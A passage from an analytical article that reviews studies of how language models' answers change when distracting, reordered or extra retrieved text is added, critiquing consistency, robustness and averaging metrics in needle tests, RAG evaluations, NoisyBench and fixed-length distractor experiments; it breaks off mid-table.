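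Comparing the models is safer, since all three faced the same number of versions. Qwen was the most consistent and Gemini the least, although Gemini was the most accurate. The preprint attributes Qwen's lead over Gemini to wrong answers that stayed wrong wherever the needles went. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose that each model was right half the time on the questions where its results were mixed. The share it always got right is then its average accuracy minus half the mixed share:

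| Model | Mixed results | Always right (estimate) | Always wrong (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 69.5% | 30% | 1% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 53.5% | 21% | 26% |
| Llama 3.3 | 64.5% | 7% | 29% |

The 1% for Gemini is probably too low. If Gemini was right 60% of the time on its mixed questions, the split would be 23% and 8%. Either way, Qwen's advantage over Gemini comes from the questions it always failed.

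The published version suggests that Llama's many wrong answers kept its consistency up, which may be part of why it scored higher than Gemini. Repeated wrong answers don't explain why Qwen had the highest consistency of the three, because it was wrong less often than Llama and its accuracy was close to 50%, where agreement by chance is lowest. Qwen seems to have had a sharper division than the other two between questions it could answer and questions it could not.

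*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) proposes a consistency score for AI agents that accounts for the largest variance possible at a given accuracy, so that a weak agent does not look stable merely because it usually fails. The paper argues that an agent which always succeeds on the same 60% of its tasks is much easier to manage than one with a 60% chance of success on every task. I would add the condition that the user has to know which 60% it is.

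The number of needles has a similar effect. Consistency varied little among questions with up to ten needles and rose markedly above ten, and Yu and colleagues put the rise down to answers that were wrong every time. The arithmetic of all-or-nothing scoring makes this easy to reproduce. Take a model that finds each needle 80% of the time, whatever else is in the document:

| Needles | Chance of a fully correct list | Chance that ten results all match |
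|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41% | 0.5% |
| 8 | 17% | 16% |
| 15 | 3.5% | 70% |

The model is equally reliable in every row, and its consistency rises only because it almost always fails on the long lists. Longer documents also led to more answers that were always wrong, though overall consistency stayed about the same.

### What a rerun would have shown

Neither version of the paper reports a rerun baseline, so in principle random variation could account for all the flips in the moved versions.

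Some of these changes were almost certainly random. When the researchers added misleading sentences, Gemini's result changed on 117 questions in at least one of the three variants, but the net loss across all three was 69 correct answers. At least 24 answers must therefore have gone from wrong to right. A misleading sentence is unlikely to help a model complete a list, so most of these improvements were probably due to chance.

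If shifting a needle by a sentence or two in a very long document amounts to no change, the small-move results are roughly what reruns would give and can serve as a makeshift baseline. Compared with small moves, Gemini's consistency was 4.5 points lower under large moves and 9 points lower under reordering. Qwen's was 2 and 3 points lower, and Llama's was 8 points lower in both cases. These drops across all three models suggest that position and order matter somewhat. However, the differences are small for a sample of 200, and the baseline fails if even a tiny shift can affect a model's answer.

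Grading errors may also have caused some of the flips. At the grader's tested error rate of about 0.5%, independent mistakes over ten versions would make about 5% of otherwise stable questions appear to flip. If its error rate on real answers were 3%, that share would be 26%.

A later experiment included the missing control. Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, gave models the same evidence in six different orders and counted the questions on which the answer changed at least once. For two Gemini models, they also ran a single order six times, at the setting meant to remove randomness. On a set of medical questions with retrieved passages, the results were:

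| Model | Answer changed over six identical runs | Answer changed over six orders |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 20% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15% | 21% |

More than half of the apparent sensitivity to order was present even when the order stayed the same. The remaining 9 points for Pro and 6 for Flash are a rough estimate of the effect of reordering. These proportions may not apply to Gemini 1.5, which was given much longer inputs and had to produce whole lists, but they show that counting changed answers without reruns can greatly overstate sensitivity to order.

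### Newer models

Finding a single fact in a long input has become much easier for language models since 2024. *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit*, from Google, reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash answers simple needle questions with great accuracy wherever the fact is, even in inputs close to the model's maximum length. That result does not cover tasks in which a model must find every fact in a list and sort them.

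Newer models are also still sensitive to order. Paruchuri and colleagues used three sets of questions with three to six evidence passages each, and put the passages in six different orders. The answer changed at least once on 13% of questions for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 23% for GPT-5.5 and 24% for Claude Opus 4.7. The average for all 18 models, most of them smaller open-weight ones, was 41%. The rerun control covered only the Gemini models, so an unknown part of the other figures is ordinary variation between runs. The gap between these percentages and the 69.5% of questions on which Gemini 1.5 had mixed results does not measure progress, because the tasks differ and the Gemini 1.5 test used ten versions, which offer more chances for a change than six.

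## Adding and reordering retrieved documents (2025 and 2026)

In the word-problem and needle experiments, researchers wrote the distractors and chose where to put the evidence, whereas in a RAG system the noise comes from the search itself. *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* (Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models cope with real search results as the number of documents grows and their order changes. The study used 1,891 questions from five datasets, two retrievers (the search systems that pick the documents), between 5 and 100 documents per question, and three orders for each set of documents. Eleven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered the questions both with and without documents.

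The scoring depends on the dataset. The researchers scored open-domain questions, which can be about almost anything, with string matching and three model graders. They scored SciFact, a set of scientific claims to verify, by exact match. For WixQA, which has customer-support questions with long answers, they used ROUGE-2 recall, the share of two-word sequences in the reference answer that also appear in the model's answer.

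Extra search results can add useful information as well as noise, because the fortieth document may contain an answer that the first five lacked. A model that is wrong with 5 documents and right with 100 has done what its user wants. Reordering is a cleaner test of consistency because the model has the same documents each time.

### Three measures of retrieval robustness

Write f(q, k, o) for the score on question q with k documents in order o, and f(q, 0) for the score without documents. Scores run from 0 to 1. The three measures are:

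no-degradation rate = share of all runs with documents where f(q, k, o) ≥ f(q, 0)

size robustness = share of increases from fewer documents (j) to more (k) where f(q, k, o) ≥ f(q, j, o)

order robustness = average, over all questions and document counts, of 1 − 2 × (standard deviation of f across the three orders)

The standard deviation of scores between 0 and 1 is at most 0.5, so doubling it puts the last measure on a scale from 0 to 1.

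As an invented example, take a question about the year in which a town's tram line opened. The model answers it correctly without documents, then gets these results:

| Documents | Order A | Order B | Order C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | right | right | wrong |
| 10 | right | right | right |
| 50 | wrong | right | right |
| 100 | right | right | wrong |

The run without documents gave the right answer, and so did nine of the twelve runs with documents, so the no-degradation rate is 75%. For size robustness, each of the three columns has three increases in the number of documents, or nine in total. Two of these turn a right answer wrong (from 10 to 50 documents in order A, and from 50 to 100 in order C), so the score is 7/9, or 78%.

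For order robustness, the row with 10 documents scores 1 because all three orders agree. In every other row, one result differs from the other two, so the standard deviation is √(2/9), about 0.47, and the row scores 0.06. The four rows average 0.29.

If the model had been wrong without documents, the same twelve answers would have earned a no-degradation rate of 100%.

### What the models scored

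Cao and colleagues state that every model scored above 75%, but in one place they say this about the geometric mean of the three measures and in another about each measure separately. The second claim is much stronger, since a model with scores of 95%, 95% and 50% would still have a geometric mean of about 77%.

Robustness was lower for long answers, with size robustness only about 0.47 on a 50-question subset of WixQA. ROUGE-2 recall is a graded score, so two differently worded answers rarely tie, and rewording an answer can lower its score without changing its meaning. Random variation in wording could therefore produce a size robustness near one half even if extra documents made no difference to quality, so I wouldn't read this result as evidence that they did harm half the time.

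Many current systems deliver documents through a tool call, in which the model requests a search and receives the results. Robustness fell for the Qwen and GPT models when they could choose whether to make the call. Models made the call at rates from 33% to over 99%. A model that skips the search answers from memory, so the drop in robustness may be due as much to the decision to search as to how the model reads the results.

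Cao and colleagues ran each configuration once, using greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable next token. The proprietary models are not fully deterministic even with this setting, so some of their apparent sensitivity to documents is ordinary variation between runs. Without repeated runs, readers cannot tell how much.

### Counting only the losses

The no-degradation rate counts only changes for the worse. This makes sense when the added text may contain the answer, since penalizing every change would also penalize a model for improving its answer with information from the documents.

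The drawback is that, with right-or-wrong scoring, a question the model fails without documents can never count as degraded. If accuracy without documents is a, the no-degradation rate cannot fall below 1 − a. A model that knows 30% of the answers is guaranteed at least 70%, and one that knows 25% reaches 75% even if the documents ruin every answer it had. The share of initially right answers that the documents spoil is easier to interpret:

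share of right answers lost = (1 − no-degradation rate) / a

Two models can have the same no-degradation rate even if one loses twice as large a share of the answers it knew without documents. At a rate of 85%, a model that knows 30% of the answers without documents loses half of them in an average run, while one that knows 60% loses a quarter. Models that know more have more answers to lose, so a high rate is harder for them to reach.

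Data from a related problem show how large this effect can be. *RAGFlip* (2026) examines what happens when developers replace an older keyword search, BM25, with a newer retriever, and the new one fails to return relevant passages that the old one had found. This is a loss of evidence, so it is a harsher change than noise, but the counting works the same way. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one passage, the results with ten documents were:

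| New retriever | Questions that lost their passages | Already answered wrongly | Answered correctly before | Of these, turned wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE | 143 | 119 | 24 | 24 |
| E5 | 156 | 121 | 35 | 33 |
| SPLADE | 125 | 105 | 20 | 19 |

Across the three retrievers, when the passage was lost, 76 of the 79 previously correct answers became wrong. Only 16.8% of the BGE losses led to a worse answer because the model had answered just 24 of those 143 questions correctly before the loss. It got all 24 wrong afterward.

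Size robustness has a similar weakness, because a model that fails with any number of documents never gets worse as more are added. All three measures also give a perfect score to a program that ignores its documents. Cao and colleagues also report a performance-weighted score, which helps to identify models that perform well as well as consistently.

### Counting gains and losses

A one-sided measure also makes random variation look like harm. If a model changes a few answers by chance, the measure counts the losses but omits the matching gains that would have shown the changes were random.

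*Quantifying and Improving the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Against Spurious Features* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether answers change when a retrieved document is altered but keeps its meaning, for instance by reversing the order of its sentences or converting it to HTML. Another language model checks that the old and new versions imply each other, and a string search confirms that the document still contains the answer. The paper's "lose rate" is the share of cases that go from right to wrong, and its "win rate" is the share that go from wrong to right. Its "robustness rate" is the share whose correctness doesn't change, which is the same as correctness consistency.

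These are some of the results for Mistral 7B, a small open model, on questions it could answer without help and with documents that contained the answer:

| Change to the document | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Unchanged | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler wording | 7.33% | 7.67% | 85.00% | 73.02% | 73.37% |
| Sentences reversed | 5.44% | 5.22% | 89.34% | 69.91% | 69.69% |
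| Converted to HTML | 9.30% | 3.67% | 87.03% | 70.81% | 65.18% |

Reversing the sentences changed the result in more than a tenth of cases but moved accuracy by only 0.2 points, because the gains almost entirely offset the losses. Reporting only that reversal spoiled 5.4% of answers would be accurate but would overstate the harm.

Which change is worst depends on the measure. Simpler wording left the smallest share of results unchanged, but HTML caused the most losses and was the only one of the three changes that clearly lowered accuracy. The losses and the net change matter most to a developer deciding whether to strip out the HTML, while the total number of flips matters most to a user who asks the same thing twice and wants the same answer. Publishing the win and lose rates side by side serves both the developer and the user.

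As in the needle test, wrong answers that stay wrong inflate a two-sided measure. When Mistral could not answer a question by itself and the documents did not contain the answer, about 99% of results stayed the same. Yang and colleagues therefore focus on documents that do contain the answer.

They also found that step-by-step reasoning did not help. On a harder set, made from cases that had flipped for two smaller models, DeepSeek-V3 kept the same result 95.6% of the time when the sentences changed order. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on V3, did so 83.3% of the time and was less stable for all five types of change. Without reruns, it is unclear how much of that gap comes from the documents.

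### How much three orders can show

Order robustness, the third measure used by Cao and colleagues, counts changes in either direction, which is appropriate when the documents stay the same. Its formula measures spread, but with right-or-wrong scoring and three orders it can give only two values for each question and document count, 1 if the orders agree and about 0.06 if they don't. The overall score is therefore very nearly the share of cases in which all three orders agree. A score of 75% corresponds to full agreement in 73.5% of cases. In the remaining cases, more than a quarter of the total, the order changes whether the answer is right, except where the difference comes from grading errors or chance variation.

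Three orders are also a small sample. Five documents can appear in 120 orders, and a hundred documents in more orders than anyone could test. If a model gets a question wrong in one order out of ten, a test with three random orders will miss the inconsistency about 73% of the time.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-RAG*, tested many more orders, using five retrieved documents totaling less than a thousand tokens. They held the gold passage in one position, rearranged the others, and measured how often this could produce a wrong answer over 1,000 questions. For Llama 3 8B, the rate was 50.8% with the gold passage first and 84.4% with it last.

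Those alarming rates need careful interpretation because the measure appears to count a question if any order leads to a wrong answer, a harsh standard when the other four documents can be arranged in 24 ways. Its definition also does not exclude questions that the model gets wrong in every order, where order cannot be the cause. The average effect of shuffling was far smaller. For a version of the model trained to withstand poor search results, a random shuffle lowered accuracy by 2.0 to 3.8 points on three sets of questions. The same version had a rate of 88.9% on the first measure with the gold passage last, though with documents from a different retriever.

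Average accuracy moved even less in a broader study. In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) arranged the top five passages in five ways, including the search ranking, its reverse and a random shuffle. On 1,500 questions, Llama 3.3 70B scored 74.33% with the ranking and 74.40% with its reverse. They conclude that position matters little in real RAG systems. That is right for this model's average accuracy, but the bounds that link accuracy to consistency allow flips on anywhere from almost none to 51% of the questions, and the published averages don't narrow that range.

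### Natural and synthetic noise

Cao and colleagues argue for testing with realistic search results because deployed systems have to handle them. Synthetic noise, which the researcher writes or selects, can be too easy or too hard in ways that don't occur in real use. However, realistic results give the researcher less control. When the number of documents rises from 5 to 50, the input gets longer and includes new distractors and possibly new evidence, so a changed answer has several possible causes. To separate them, the researcher has to set the proportion of hard distractors.

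Cuconasu and colleagues ran both kinds of test, and their results show the difference. They rated each irrelevant passage by showing it to a model with no other passages and measuring the probability that the model would attempt an answer when it should have declined. They called a passage a hard distractor if this probability was above 0.8 and a weak one if it was below 0.2. In the synthetic test, Qwen 2.5 7B received one relevant passage and four weak distractors. Accuracy ranged from 79.0% with the relevant passage second to 82.7% with it last. Replacing one weak distractor with a hard one lowered accuracy by about 6 points.

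When retrievers matched passages by meaning, over 60% of questions had at least one hard distractor in the top ten real search results. The better retrievers returned more passages that were relevant but also more that were misleading, and the misleading ones usually ranked near the top. Padding the input with random web pages would not test for this.

Cuconasu and colleagues think this is also why position matters less in practice. If the highest-ranked passages are placed where the model attends most, both the evidence and the worst distractors end up there. The explanation is plausible, but their results fit it better for some models than for others. For Qwen, the best and worst arrangements of real results differed by 3.2 points, close to the 3.7 points in the synthetic test. The difference was clearly smaller for the two larger Llama models, at about 1 point.

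Adding synthetic noise can also unintentionally remove evidence the model needs. Muthyam (2026), in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, replaced each retrieved passage with a random one at a set probability. As this probability rose from 10% to 30%, the average F1 score of a small, older model fell from 0.548 to 0.442. But the replacements also removed gold passages, and the share of inputs containing the answer fell from 67.2% to 54.1%. Both figures dropped by about a fifth, so missing evidence, rather than distraction, could account for the whole decline in F1.

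Adding real search results caused a different problem in the same experiment. When the number of passages rose from three to five, more of the inputs contained the answer (79.6%, up from 74.9%), but F1 fell from 0.540 to 0.426. The drop looks like an effect of distraction, though Muthyam also suggests truncation as a cause. The model's input was limited to 512 tokens and the question came after the passages, so the limit may have cut off part of the question in the longest inputs.

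## Eleven benchmarks with distracting text added (2026)

Lee and colleagues introduced NoisyBench in January 2026. It adds long distractors to eleven existing benchmarks and compares average scores with and without them, which lets researchers use real questions while controlling the noise. It uses three kinds of noise, so researchers can compare the effect of unrelated text with that of text resembling the question. The published results are almost all averages and do not show how many individual answers changed.

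### Design

The benchmarks cover four kinds of task:

- Document question answering: SealQA, MultihopRAG and MuSiQue.
- Reasoning: BBEH-Mini (logic), AIME 2025 (competition math) and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science).
- Alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its makers intend: two sets of multiple-choice questions about self-awareness and survival instinct, and BBQ, a test of social bias.
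- Tool use: the retail and airline tasks of TauBench, in which the model acts as a customer-service agent.

Each of the 2,766 questions appears in four conditions. The first has no added text, the second adds random documents, and the third adds random conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot logs. The fourth adds hard distractors. For the three document sets, these come from the original benchmarks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote them for the other benchmarks. The added text comes before the question and is usually longer than 12,000 tokens.

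In the document sets, the gold passage stays in the input. One question is which team first won back-to-back Asian Cup titles. The gold passage reports South Korea's wins in 1956 and 1960. The hard distractor describes Japan as the most successful team, with four titles, and a distracted model answers "Japan".

A language model then filters out unsuitable distractors. Given the question, the correct answer and the distractor, it checks that the distractor leaves the question unchanged, then that it neither contains nor implies the answer. This removed 2.7% of the samples. The prompts for both checks seem to be written for wrong options in a multiple-choice quiz. One prompt requires the distractor to be a date if the answer is a date, which makes little sense for a long document. The low rejection rate is therefore weak evidence that the remaining distractors are irrelevant. GPT-5.5 rejected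 most of the added clauses it screened in the retest of Apple's math problems, though by a different standard.

### Scores with each kind of noise

Lee and colleagues tested seven reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. These are the percentage scores of the three largest open or commercial models for which the contrast is clearest. "All eleven" is the paper's overall average.

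| Benchmark | Model | Clean | Random documents | Random chat | Hard distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SealQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.6 | 65.1 | 64.8 | 64.0 |
| | DeepSeek R1 | 60.4 | 51.2 | 50.7 | 41.4 |
| | gpt-oss-120b | 60.4 | 53.4 | 53.5 | 37.6 |
| MultihopRAG | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.0 | 81.0 | 82.8 | 33.0 |
| | DeepSeek R1 | 70.0 | 41.0 | 65.3 | 63.3 |
| | gpt-oss-120b | 77.0 | 74.0 | 71.3 | 72.4 |
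| MuSiQue | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.3 | 85.0 | 84.9 | 37.4 |
| | DeepSeek R1 | 80.0 | 69.0 | 72.3 | 67.2 |
| | gpt-oss-120b | 85.0 | 74.0 | 69.4 | 64.3 |
| All eleven | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| | DeepSeek R1 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| | gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |

Hard distractors lowered scores the most overall, and the model with the best average on clean inputs was not the most robust. The pattern is much less regular within the document sets. Gemini lost 51 points on MultihopRAG and almost nothing on SealQA, while gpt-oss-120b lost 5 points on MultihopRAG and 23 on SealQA. DeepSeek R1 did far worse on MultihopRAG with random documents than with hard distractors, which is hard to explain by distraction.

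On MultihopRAG with hard distractors, five of the seven models scored between 26% and 33%, while R1 and gpt-oss-120b scored 63% and 72%. Lee and colleagues ran only those two through an outside hosting service, Together AI, so a difference in setup may have contributed to the gap.

### The headline drop of 80%

The paper's abstract reports a drop of up to 80% in state-of-the-art models. The 80% drop was in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained to imitate R1. The worst drop for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 38.3%. These drops are relative, so a fall from 50% to 25% counts as a 50% drop.

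The size of the drop also depends on the kind of average used. Lee and colleagues use the harmonic mean, which is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals. The harmonic mean of 99 and 1 is about 2, whereas the arithmetic mean is 50. With hard distractors, the small model scored 0.8% on TauBench's retail tasks, which pulls its average down sharply. Doubling that score to 1.6% would reduce the overall drop from 81% to 70%, and leaving out the retail tasks would reduce it to 51%.

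Arithmetic means of the same scores give smaller drops for every model:

| Model | Harmonic mean, clean to hard | Drop | Arithmetic mean, clean to hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 to 48.0 | 38% | 80.2 to 57.0 | 29% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 72.4 to 47.6 | 34% | 75.8 to 57.1 | 25% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 to 50.2 | 30% | 75.4 to 59.8 | 21% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 to 6.3 | 81% | 48.5 to 26.8 | 45% |

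Lee and colleagues cite the small model's 64.2% drop with random documents as evidence that even irrelevant text disrupts reasoning. Without the harmonic mean, the drop is 25%, which is still substantial. A harmonic mean is defensible if a model must be competent at everything, but it is a poor measure of how much noise harms performance on a typical task.

It may also explain an odd result from another experiment, in which Lee and colleagues mixed kinds of noise while keeping the total length constant. The small model lost 64% with random documents alone and 29% with chat alone, but only 11% with the two mixed. They conclude that mixtures hurt performance more than any single kind of noise. For the two Qwen models, this holds for the mixture of all three kinds, but hard distractors alone hurt performance more than hard distractors mixed with one other kind.

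### The bias test

BBQ questions often lack the information needed to answer them, in which case the correct choice is an option such as "not enough info". Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 94.0% to 60.5%, and DeepSeek R1's fell from 93.0% to 33.7%. Lee and colleagues attribute these drops to random distractors, but their table lists the lower scores under hard distractors. With random documents, Gemini scored 90.0% and R1 scored 87.0%. With random chat, they scored 84.0% and 85.0%, respectively.

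The distinction matters because some of the hard distractors may not be noise. One question describes two parents, Noor and Miguel, who refused to sign a permission slip, and asks who strictly obeys their husband. The distractor includes a story in which Noor accepts her husband's view, and the model chose Noor. In the clean version, the model's written reasoning repeats an instruction that each accompanying document "advocates for one specific option". That instruction gives a model some reason to pick a person, so the lower score is not clear evidence of bias.

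Random text did have a large effect elsewhere. Adding unrelated chat lowered Gemini's score on the survival-instinct questions from 84.4% to 53.7% and its score on retail tasks from 74.8% to 40.0%. But random documents improved safety on two sets of prompts designed to trick models into giving harmful answers, raising Gemini's average refusal rate from 38.1% to 49.0%.

### What the averages leave out

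A small drop in score reveals little about correctness consistency. Gemini's SealQA score fell only 1.6 points with hard distractors, from 65.6% to 64.0%. If each score is the share of questions answered correctly, Gemini's correctness consistency could be anywhere from 29.6% to 98.4%.

A large drop is more informative. Gemini's accuracy on MuSiQue fell from 87.3% to 37.4%, so its answers to at least 49.9% of all questions went from right to wrong. The share could be at most 62.6%, which would require all of the 12.7% it first got wrong to become right.

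The scoring rules add another difficulty. Lee and colleagues replaced accuracy with pass@k on most benchmarks because accuracy varies widely between runs of reasoning models. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, and they set k to 8 where the original benchmark did not specify it. For TauBench they used pass^k, which requires all k attempts to be right. If attempts are independent, the two scores respond very differently to the same decline:

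| Chance of success per attempt | At least one of eight right | All eight right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | over 99.9% | 43% |
| 80% | over 99.9% | 17% |
| 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |

Pass@8 would hide nearly all instability in the top two rows, and pass^8 would magnify it. However, some published scores are hard to reconcile with pass@8. Random guessing would get at least one of eight attempts right on about 90% of four-option questions, yet the small distilled model scored 30.0% on clean GPQA. Either the model repeatedly gave the same wrong answers or, more likely, the figure is closer to ordinary accuracy. Wherever Lee and colleagues sampled eight answers, they could have used the clean runs as a baseline for how much answers vary between reruns.

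### Longer reasoning and uncertainty

Lee and colleagues changed the paper's subtitle to *How Test-Time Reasoning Fails with Contextual Distractors* for the 2026 ICLR conference. Test-time reasoning is the working a model writes before its answer. To study it, they generated five answers to each question, sorted them by length, and compared the accuracy of shorter and longer ones. On clean inputs, longer answers were less accurate for BBQ and BBEH-Mini but more accurate for MuSiQue and the retail tasks. With hard distractors, longer answers were less accurate on all four.

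Comparing answers to the same question is a good control for difficulty, because hard questions get longer answers, but it doesn't show that extra reasoning causes mistakes. If a model's reasoning goes wrong on one attempt, the model may write more while correcting it, so the error may cause the extra length.

Changing the reasoning setting is a better test, and in newer models, longer reasoning under distraction seems to help some and harm others. *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026) reports how often false medical statements misled a model. For the most harmful statements, more reasoning lowered this rate from 39.6% to 36.1% for GPT-5.4, but raised it from 61.7% to 65.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 37.5% to 54.0% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Those statements are misleading rather than irrelevant. On questions with noisy search results, *SealQA*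 found no reliable gain from extra reasoning in GPT-5 and OpenAI's o-series models.

Lee and colleagues also found that models write more when the distractor resembles the question, and that the distractor's length has little effect. They pooled the three kinds of noise in this analysis, so the distractors most similar to the question are probably mainly hard ones. The similarity result therefore partly repeats the finding that hard distractors are worse.

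In another test, they added up to ten hard distractors and measured entropy, which is high when the model's probabilities are spread over many possible next tokens. Entropy is 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely and 0.20 when the split is 95 to 5. It rose with the number of distractors on all four benchmarks tested. But the score uses the ten most uncertain tokens in each response, and a longer response has more tokens to choose from, so some of the rise could be due to length. Uncertainty about wording also doesn't show that the final answer would change, since a model may reach the same conclusion with either of two phrases.

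### Agents with tools

An agent is a model that works in several steps and can use tools such as a search system or a calculator. Lee and colleagues gave such tools to three of the smaller models. Average scores improved on clean inputs but fell below those of the plain models under every kind of noise. The researchers suggest that agents rely too heavily on what their tools return and carry early mistakes into later steps.

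*Are Tools All We Need?*, a follow-up by Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), points to another cause. On clean grade-school problems, GPT-4.1-mini scored 93.2% with plain reasoning and 75.4% as an agent with a calculator. With distractors about similar people or things, the scores were 89.2% and 76.6%. The agent was worse in both conditions, but only plain reasoning lost accuracy when the noise was added. Giving the agent clean evidence did not help. Most of the loss came from the procedure for calling tools. On document questions from HotpotQA, the agents trailed by only 0.6 to 2.5 points. These results do not refute the reversal in NoisyBench, where the agents did better on clean inputs, but they show why agents and plain reasoning need to be compared on clean inputs as well as noisy ones.

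### Training models to find the useful text

Lee and colleagues report that prompting and fine-tuning on worked examples mostly failed to improve robustness. But Zhang, Huang and colleagues found in *GSM-Noise* that both methods helped on noisy math problems when they taught models to clean up the input before solving.

Lee and colleagues had more success with reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce more of the answers that earn a reward. They ask the model to copy or paraphrase the useful information into a marked part of its response. A second model compares that part with a reference, and if they match, the response earns a Rationale-Aware Reward (RARE) in addition to any reward for a correct answer.

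The largest reported gain is 306.5%, in the harmonic mean score of the small distilled model with hard distractors, which rose from 6.3 to 25.6 with RARE. Most of this improvement came from rewarding correct answers, which alone raised the score to 23.4. The model's arithmetic mean score rose from 26.8% to 42.4%, a gain of 58%.

Another reported gain, 55.4% for Qwen3-4B with random documents, comes from a miscalculated average. The harmonic mean of the eleven scores is about 44.6, not 55.5, which makes the gain 25%. With that correction, RARE scored between 0.2 and 6.5 points higher than ordinary reinforcement learning in the nine comparisons.

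The baselines for the Qwen models are also doubtful. With random documents, Qwen3-4B scored 60.0% on AIME in the main results but 18.7% in the training experiment before any training, although the paper describes it as the same model. Even after training with RARE, it reached only 28.8%.

### Newer models

Some models released after NoisyBench handle distractors far better, at least on short problems. Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *QMFOL*, built 576 logic problems and added up to 20 irrelevant rules to each. The added rules share terms with the problem but are constructed so that they cannot change whether any conclusion follows, which is a much firmer guarantee of irrelevance than a model's judgment that a document is irrelevant. As the number of added rules rose from zero to 20, accuracy fell from 99.65% to 98.78% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 85.94% to 76.56% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

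When a model makes few errors, as Gemini did, the averages limit how many results can have changed. Gemini got 2 problems wrong without the added rules and 7 wrong with them, so at most 9 results can have changed. Claude's errors rose from 81 to 135, so anywhere from 54 to 216 of its results could have changed.

Smaller open models vary widely. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.5-9B solved every four-step logic problem with 128 irrelevant rules added, while DeepSeek-R1-14B's accuracy fell to 65% with 64. The kind of noise also matters. Random documents lowered gpt-oss-120b's average NoisyBench score by 15%, but on average, its performance barely changed when Zhang and colleagues gave it meaningless text.

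## Varying the share of misleading passages at a fixed length (2026)

Adding noise usually lengthens the input too, so one way to separate the effect of content from that of length is to hold the total length constant and change only the mixture. *The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) did this with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, gradually replacing harmless filler with hard distractors. Most of the drop in performance came while the share of distractors was still small. On one set of questions, replacing a tenth of the filler lowered each of four models' performance by at least half as much as replacing all of it.

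### The mixtures

Each input contains a question, a gold passage and enough distractors to reach the chosen length, with the passages in random order. The questions come from Natural Questions, TriviaQA, PopQA and HotpotQA, with 200 per setting. Each distractor has about 100 to 150 tokens, so an input of 128,000 tokens holds roughly a thousand of them. There are three kinds:

- Easy filler repeats "The grass is green. The sky is blue."
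- Random filler consists of arbitrary Wikipedia passages.
- Hard distractors are Wikipedia passages that a keyword search returns for the question. GPT-4o-mini screened out any that contained the answer.

Gao and colleagues mixed hard distractors with either easy or random filler. They tested twelve proportions of hard distractors, from 0% to 100%, at six input lengths starting at 4,000 tokens. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers. A manual check of 400 of its verdicts found that it had marked 17 correct answers as wrong, and such errors could make some consistent answers appear to have changed.

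### The drop ratio

To measure how early the loss comes, Gao and colleagues define

drop ratio = (accuracy at 0% hard − accuracy at 10% hard) / (accuracy at 0% hard − accuracy at 100% hard)

A steady decline would give 0.1. These are the accuracies on Natural Questions at 128,000 tokens with easy filler, and the ratios that follow from them:

| Model | 0% hard | 1% hard | 10% hard | 100% hard | Drop ratio |
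|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.5% | 35.0% | 29.0% | 23.0% | 0.82 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.0% | 69.0% | 45.5% | 32.5% | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.0% | 85.5% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 91.5% | 88.0% | 84.5% | 77.5% | 0.50 |

The paper's text gives 0.58 as the ratio for Qwen 2.5 7B, but that value fits Llama 3.1 8B. Either figure is far above 0.1. The pattern is weaker for the largest model on TriviaQA (ratio 0.32) and PopQA (0.22).

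The ratio becomes meaningless when the total loss is small. With random filler on HotpotQA, Qwen3-Next scored 69.0% with no hard distractors, 67.0% with 10% and 69.5% with 100%. These nearly equal scores give a ratio of −4.

At 128,000 tokens, a share of one tenth means about a hundred misleading passages, far more than most search systems give a model. One percent, or about ten passages, is closer to ordinary use. At that share, Llama 3.2 1B lost 20.5 points and Qwen 2.5 7B gained one point.

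The curve may flatten because models can answer some of these questions from memory, and misleading passages are unlikely to push accuracy far below what memory alone would give. Gao and colleagues report no scores without documents, so it is unclear how much of the plateau this explains.

### Why the first few distractors cost the most

Their explanation is based on attention, the step in which a model weighs the earlier tokens as it computes the next one. Each earlier token gets a score z, and its weight is e^z divided by the sum of e^z over all tokens. The weights therefore add up to 1, and raising one token's score lowers the weight of every other token.

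Suppose the gold passage and N distractors all have L tokens. Every gold token has score g, every hard token h and every easy token s, and a share p of the distractors is hard. The gold passage then contributes L·e^g to the sum, the hard distractors pN·L·e^h, and the easy ones (1 − p)N·L·e^s. L cancels, which leaves

attention on gold = e^g / (e^g + pN·e^h + (1 − p)N·e^s)

In an example with 100 distractors, the gold passage scores 9, each hard distractor scores 8 and each easy one scores 1. The exponentials are about 8,103 for e^9, 2,981 for e^8 and 2.7 for e^1.

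| Hard distractors | Calculation | Attention on gold |
|---|---|---|
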